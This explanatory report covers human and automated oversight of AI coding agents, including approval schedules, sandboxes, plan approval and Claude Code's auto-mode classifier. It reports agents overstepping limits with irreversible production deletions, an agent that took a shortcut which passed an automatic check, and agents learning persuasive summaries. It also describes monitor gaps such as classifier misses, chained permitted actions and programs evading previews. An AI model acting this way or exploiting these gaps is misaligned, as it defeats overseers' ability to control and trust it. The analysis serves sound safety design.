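Learning to defer treats each case as a separate decision, but an agent's mistakes often affect later steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) study when an agent should pause for confirmation during a long task. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents that reported only at the end. When a result was wrong, people usually read the history from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

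Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a calculation. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to one step and will next check at a later step, j. The expected time for that stretch is roughly:

time to confirm + Σ [chance that the first error is at step m × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo steps m to j)]

The sum covers every step since the last check. An error at step 2 of a ten-step task spoils nine steps if the user checks only at the end, but four if they check after step 5. More checks mean less work to redo, but each one takes time. The program works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected total.

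They tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end, with an error planted at the same stage both times. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to consider.

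Nearly all the time saved came from catching early errors. Checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. The saving would also be smaller for a more reliable agent. The schedules were based on a success rate of 87.5% to 93% per step, at which only about a third of tasks finish without an error.

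Zhou and colleagues' schedule minimises time, whereas an approval gate is meant to prevent harm. Their formula treats an error as time spent redoing steps, but a company can't take back a confidential file once it has been sent. Many agents prepare a file first and send it last, so the late check that slightly lengthened the task in the experiment could be the most important one. Zhou and colleagues suggest including money and risk in the formula, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is.

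Their model also assumes that a user who checks will always notice an error, but in their preliminary study, people missed an error in five of 40 trials. A company could use the time-saving schedule for steps it can undo and the priority rule for those it can't.

Another way to limit interruptions is to ration them, as *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) does for agents that ask their users questions. Rationing could work for questions about preferences, but it would be dangerous for approvals, because an agent that had used up its allowance on trivial requests could delete a database without asking.

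### Where the estimates can mislead

Nobody at the example company really knows whether 2% of production deletions are harmful, but the order of the list would stay the same even if the probability estimates were far off. Deletions would stay above messages unless fewer than about 0.09% of deletions were harmful. Even if every file edit were harmful, a minute spent reviewing edits would be worth only $3, the same as a minute spent reviewing messages.

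Errors in the estimated loss are more likely to change the ranking, because a class can mix actions with very different consequences. Suppose 35 of the 3,935 edits change the settings that control how the company releases software, and a mistake in one of those costs $5,000. If the probability of harm and the catch rate are the same as for other edits, reviewing these 35 is worth $30 a minute and takes less than 18 minutes in total, so they should be a separate class. Dividing the actions into sensible classes therefore matters more than deciding whether the probability of harm is 1% or 2%.

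The company can improve its estimates as results arrive. For an agent's success rate, Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an assumed record and adding real outcomes to it. The same method gives a probability of harm:

estimated probability = (assumed harmful actions + observed harmful actions) / (assumed actions + observed actions)

A company that starts by assuming one harmful deletion in 20, then sees 180 harmless ones, would lower its estimate of the harm rate from 5% to 0.5%. It would have to check the outcomes, because an approval doesn't prove that a deletion was harmless.

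People may also disagree about what is risky. In Turan's simulation, the majority view of the three artificial reviewers matched Turan's labels only 74% of the time. Turan found that they differed mainly in how much risk they would tolerate. In the priority rule, that is largely a disagreement about the size of the loss. If a cautious manager puts the cost of a wrong message at $20,000 and a relaxed one puts it at $500, reviewing messages is worth $30 a minute to the cautious manager and 75 cents a minute to the relaxed one. Both would still put messages between deletions and edits. But if a reviewer costs $1 a minute, only the cautious manager would hire another person to review them. Whoever is responsible for the customers should make the decision, so that it doesn't depend on which reviewer is on duty.

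Harm that builds up over several steps is a harder problem. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice case, software that scored each action separately would rate the two steps as a $5 file edit and an ordinary message. If a record of where the file's contents came from raises the probability of harm from 0.5% to 50%, reviewing the message is worth $300 a minute instead of $3. Even if a high score brings the request to a person, they may miss the connection between the steps, as some of the volunteers did.

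Some chains are easier to detect. An agent could make a thousand $5 payments, each too small to justify a review. A fixed rule that adds up payments to the same account would stop this without anyone having to judge individual payments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends fixed rules wherever one record is enough to show a violation, such as an attempt to write outside an allowed folder. It recommends using a language model as a judge only when the evidence is spread over several records, for instance when a series of permitted actions together gets around a control.

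### A random sample of the rest

Once a company stops reviewing file edits, it also stops checking its estimate that 1% are harmful and cost $5 each. That estimate could be wrong from the start, or become wrong when the company changes the agent's model, and the priority rule would still send the reviewer to other actions.

Alves and colleagues propose periodically giving experts randomly selected cases. When a system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst looks worse than colleagues, and random cases allow a fair comparison. The results also help retrain the system as people's behaviour changes. A company can use the same method on actions that normally run without review.

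The selection has to be random. If the reviewer picks edits that look suspicious, the share that turn out to be harmful says little about the rest. With a random sample, the precision depends almost entirely on the number of edits checked and hardly at all on how many the agents made:

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) / n]

Here p is the share of harmful edits and n is the sample size. A sample of 320 is therefore about as informative for a company with 4,000 edits as for one with four million.

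In the example, the 32 spare minutes are enough to check 16 edits a day at two minutes each, or 320 in 20 working days. If 1% of edits are harmful, the sample should contain about three harmful ones. If 10% are, it should contain about 32, and the company would know that something was wrong. If the reviewer finds none, the company can be 95% confident that the share is below about 3/320, or 0.9%. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful edit in the sample, so sampled edits need more than the 30 seconds of review in the table.

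The reviewer should also record what each mistake would have cost. If harmful edits cost $500 each instead of $5, reviewing edits is worth as much per minute as reviewing messages. Because the edits are reversible, the reviewer can check the sampled edits after they run, without delaying any agents. A company could also sample some kinds of edit more heavily, provided it adjusts the totals to match. If it checks one in 50 edits to settings and one in 500 of the others, each harmful settings edit it finds counts as 50, and each other harmful edit counts as 500.

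A small sample usually reveals common mistakes but can easily miss rare, catastrophic ones. If one edit a week were catastrophic, a sample of 16 edits a day would have only about a 19% chance of including even one of them in a year. To prevent such edits, the company has to identify in advance the files where a bad change could do that much damage, and require approval before anyone or any agent changes them.

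## What lets people cover more

The example company's reviewer has time for 126 two-minute decisions a day, but the company's agents take 4,000 actions. The company can design the system so that fewer actions need a decision, let one decision cover more actions, show the reviewer better evidence, or have software decide first. The number of prompts saved isn't enough to judge these options, because each one also changes how much assurance an approval provides.

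### Fewer requests

In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code. Inside it, the agent can read files and change those in its workspace without asking, but it has no network access by default. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. If the example company's agents requested approval for all 4,000 actions, the same cut would leave 640 requests. At two minutes each, those would take about five reviewers instead of 32.

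Unlike an approval prompt, a sandbox works even when nobody is paying attention. An agent can't leak a password it can't reach, even if a reviewer approves the action. Anthropic relies on an even stricter boundary for Claude Cowork, its product for general office work, because it doesn't expect those users to be able to judge a shell command. But an agent can still ruin the files inside its sandbox, and many tasks require access to something outside it.

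Narrow permissions apply the same idea to a single resource. An agent that can read a database but not change it needs no approval gate for deletions. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, agents can edit the user's project folders without a prompt. Writing anywhere else in the user's home directory always requires approval, because it could change the agent's own permissions. Submitting a computing job also requires approval, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

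Lists of pre-approved commands help less. *Aegis OS* (2026) applied one to records of 52 real coding sessions with 28,087 tool calls. The list allowed edits inside the project and common commands such as running tests, but 28.5% of calls would still have needed an approval prompt, or about 154 per session. Many of these were chained commands or snippets of Python, which aren't safe to pre-approve with a list.

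A company can also let agents take actions it can undo without asking a person to approve them first. This works only if somebody notices the damage and it can still be undone. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested YoloFS, a system that shows an agent a summary of its file changes after each command so that the agent can reverse them. In 102 tasks with a destructive tool, the agent reversed changes in 66. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

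Restoring a file doesn't retrieve a password that the agent has already sent. On the other benchmark, which included leaked credentials, YoloFS did no better than having no approval at all. Tasks ended in harm 21.2% of the time with YoloFS and 19.7% of the time with no approval.

### Larger units

*Aegis OS* also tested a single approval per task. The agent works on a private copy of the files, and a person decides once whether to apply its changes to the real project. In 50 synthetic tasks of 30 steps each, this required 50 approvals instead of about 860, a reduction of 94%.

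The saving in human time is less certain, because the paper's estimates imply five seconds per approval, whether it covers one command or a whole task. If reviewing a prompt takes 30 seconds and reviewing a finished task takes ten minutes, the 860 prompts take 430 minutes and the 50 tasks take 500. Reviewing whole tasks may still be better, because the reviewer can see how the steps fit together. Partly for this reason, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that agents finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes at once.

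A reviewer of finished work sees what the agent did, but waiting until then is safe only if the agent worked on a copy. Plan approval happens before the agent starts, so it can also cover irreversible actions. Users reject far more plans than permission prompts, but the agent might not follow the plan they approve.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes how an agent's goal, plan and execution can diverge. Plans often change while the agent works. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent was supposed to calculate each fruit fly's average speed with a light on and off, then average the results across all the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic check. Someone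 who approved the expected plan and then checked only the final numbers would have missed the error.

An agent can also follow the wording of a plan and still cause damage that the reviewer didn't anticipate. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs "make clean && make" to remove temporary files and rebuild a program. A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes, so the same plan could delete only temporary files in one project but also delete the source code and its history in another.

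Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. How wrong this is depends on how often agents depart from their plans. Suppose each step has a chance d of departing from what the reviewer approved, and the approval covers nothing from the first departure onwards. For a plan of n steps, the expected number of steps covered is:

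covered steps = (1 − d) × [1 − (1 − d)ⁿ] / d

Approving a plan covers an agent's steps only until the agent departs from the plan. If the chance of departing is 2% at each step, approving a 20-step plan covers about 16 steps on average. At 10%, it covers about eight. A reviewer who approves 25 such plans in a day appears to have covered 500 actions, but the real number would be about 400 at 2% and 200 at 10%.

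The company can reduce this gap by having software enforce the plan. If the approval names the files, recipients and amounts, the software can stop any action outside those limits and ask the reviewer again. This works for "email summary.csv to the auditor" but not for "clean up the old branches", because a fixed rule can't identify which branches the reviewer meant. Approving the plan is therefore a poor substitute for separately approving a deletion or payment whose details the agent will choose later.

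### Better evidence on the screen

Better evidence can make each decision more accurate without making it faster, as Hossain and colleagues' consequence summary did.

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that finds out what a command does by running it in an isolated environment. Caper records the effects and withholds the output until an approver decides. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

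The approver in the experiment was a language model, so the results show the value of the evidence but not how well people would use it. Each of the 102 tasks with a destructive tool had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command. The table shows how the same approver did with different evidence.

| Evidence given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
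|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also a report of the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects was enough to reduce harm, but the approver still blocked most harmless commands. Observing the effects helped mainly by preventing nearly all of these needless blocks. Seeing the observed effects might help a person in the same way when a prompt shows only "python3 setup.py". In the larger benchmark, the median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full technical record, so a reviewer could realistically read it.

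Caper can't safely preview anything that reaches outside its isolated environment, so it turns off network access and reports attempted connections. A malicious program could also detect that it is being tested, or delay its damage until the preview ends.

Reviewers can cover more when they have a quick way to check a result. Showing them more doesn't help by itself. Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log contained 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. By contrast, a researcher at the fruit fly laboratory could check an analysis of walking with a plot of two legs. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so if the lines on the plot don't alternate, something is wrong.

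The plot can't reveal every mistake. If an agent moves data between a program that numbers video frames from 0 and another that starts at 1, every label may be off by one frame while the plot still looks plausible. A company therefore has to decide which mistakes matter most and design the screen to show those.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is the clearest documented example of an automated reviewer that decides before a person does. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the starting mode on every plan since a recent release. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions pass through up to three tiers:

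- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed, but auto mode sets aside very broad rules, such as one allowing any Python command.
- Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control.
- Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action.

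The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second runs only if the first flags the action, and it reasons step by step about the same information. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for an action and keeps instructions planted in a file or web page away from the classifier.

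| | Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage therefore removes most needless blocks but increases the number of harmful actions that get through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. Users know what they meant, so they have an advantage over the classifier here if they read the prompt.

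The 17% comes from only 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to catch.

The rates are also for an early version of auto mode. Anthropic later strengthened it using attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were synthetic and deliberately malicious, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17%.

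### What filtering does to the reviewer's queue

Suppose four of the company's 4,000 daily actions are seriously harmful, and the classifier's error rates apply to all 4,000. The table shows what would happen if one reviewer had 252 minutes a day to check everything the classifier flagged.

| Filter | Actions in the queue | Harmful ones among them | Prevalence | Time for each | Harmful actions that pass unseen |
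|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% | 4 seconds | 0 |
| First stage | 343 | 3.7 | 1.1% | 44 seconds | 0.3 |
| Full pipeline | 19 | 3.3 | 17% | 13 minutes | 0.7 |

With the full pipeline, the queue contains about 16 harmless actions and three harmful ones. The reviewer has time to open files and investigate, and can no longer assume that almost everything is safe. In the earlier example, which used a reviewer sensitivity of 2 and Turan's penalties, the best catch rate rises from 31% at a prevalence of 0.1% to about 98% at 17%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because harmless actions that trigger the filter tend to look dangerous.

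The drawback is that 0.7 harmful actions a day, or about 14 in 20 working days, never reach the reviewer. The confidence interval for the 17% gives a range of 0.4 to 1.2 a day. A random sample of 16 allowed actions a day would include one of these harmful actions only about once every 370 working days.

Auto mode doesn't normally create this queue. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user directly. Claude Code falls back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

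Letting a person overrule the pipeline's blocks can increase the total penalty. The pipeline stops 3.3 of the four harmful actions. A person who caught 76% of harmful actions and wrongly rejected 14% of harmless ones, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did, would let 0.8 of those 3.3 run and release about 14 harmless ones. Under Turan's penalties, the extra harm adds 40 points and the released actions remove 14. Overruling would be worthwhile only if the person caught more than about 92% of harmful actions, or even more if the agent could easily work around a mistaken block.

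A reviewer who checks only blocked actions can't stop harmful actions that the classifier fails to block. To catch some of these, the company could send every production deletion to a person, whether or not the classifier blocks it.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar automated reviewer, which handles only requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. OpenAI instructs the agent to respond to a rejection by either finding another way to continue or stopping to ask the user. It found another way after four of the rejections and stopped to ask after three.

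With manual approval, a person would have decided on all 720 requests, a gated share of 7.2%. With the automated reviewer, the person gets three, or 0.03%. Software now checks actions that people might have approved without reading, but people review far fewer actions. The automated reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead it, and that harmful actions inside the sandbox never reach it.

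### Evidence from real use

Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, severe unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Severe meant a grade of at least 7 out of 10, or damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Unrequested harm was also more common in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained severe harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all 63 harmful ones in each mode, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the systems flagged.

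The users and tasks may also have differed. A careful engineer might choose manual approval because the agent has access to a production database, where a mistake does more damage. But auto mode sessions may run longer and include more actions, in which case a per-session comparison would understate auto mode's advantage. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and those users may not be typical. The comparison gives some reason to think that auto mode is safer than manual approval as people actually practise it, but the true difference could be much smaller than reported.

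Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be less safe than carefully reviewing every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Outside researchers have also reported failures of auto mode, including in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026).

The advice is sensible because such changes are few and the damage can be permanent. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists incidents in which Claude Code and agents from Replit, Google and Cursor took irreversible actions on production systems. Under the earlier priority rule, the company's five daily deletions needed 50 minutes of review. Even if auto mode caught 83% of the harmful ones, the remaining losses would average $850 a day, so the review would still be worthwhile.

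### The case for designing around the reviewer

All four changes reduce the work people do, and critics argue that this gradually makes people less able to do the rest. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the task and follows what is happening. When something unusual goes wrong, the operator needs the skill and awareness that have faded. A developer who no longer writes database code may not recognise the mistake in a flagged change, even with 13 minutes to judge it.

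Training agents to win reviewers' approval could make poor review more likely. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to write persuasive summaries instead of informative ones.

Passi and Singh add that more reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. They object to treating the user as the safety mechanism. A person can intervene only if they know what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Developers have to design systems that make this possible, and employers have to provide the time, training and authority, or the user mainly serves as someone to blame. Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent.

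Neither paper calls for a return to approving every command. Mitchell and colleagues recommend limits on what agents may do, batch review and automated checks, much like the measures above. But they argue that better tools aren't enough, and that reviewers should also record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, regularly do the work without AI, and move between tasks. Someone who benefits from an approval shouldn't grant it. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the employer could offer a break or retraining.

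The evidence for skill loss is suggestive but mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of people losing skills and thinking less critically when they rely on automation, and of developers feeling distant from the code they must review. They also cite early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of this measures whether people who supervise agents for a year catch fewer harmful actions than they did at the start, and brain activity during essay writing is especially weak evidence about that.

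Practice can make reviewers better, as it may have done for the patent examiners whose grant rates fell over the years. A filtered queue with three harmful actions a day might keep a reviewer better practised at spotting danger than 4,000 routine prompts would. But recognising a suspicious command is different from understanding the system it affects, and people may need to do some of the work themselves to keep that understanding.

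In Anthropic's usage data, experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. They may have learned when to pay attention, or they may check less and notice problems later. The data don't measure how much harm the interruptions prevented.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because evaluating a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that reviewers' skills will keep declining. To find out, an employer could randomly assign some reviewers to work without AI for half a day each week, and compare the groups' catch rates on planted cases over a year or more.

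That half day would take about a tenth of a full-time reviewer's week, reducing the daily average from 126 decisions to 113. If the reviewer's catch rate is 70% with regular practice, the practice increases total catches only if the rate would otherwise fall below 63%. A company with a filtered queue of 19 actions has time to spare, so a much smaller benefit could justify the practice.
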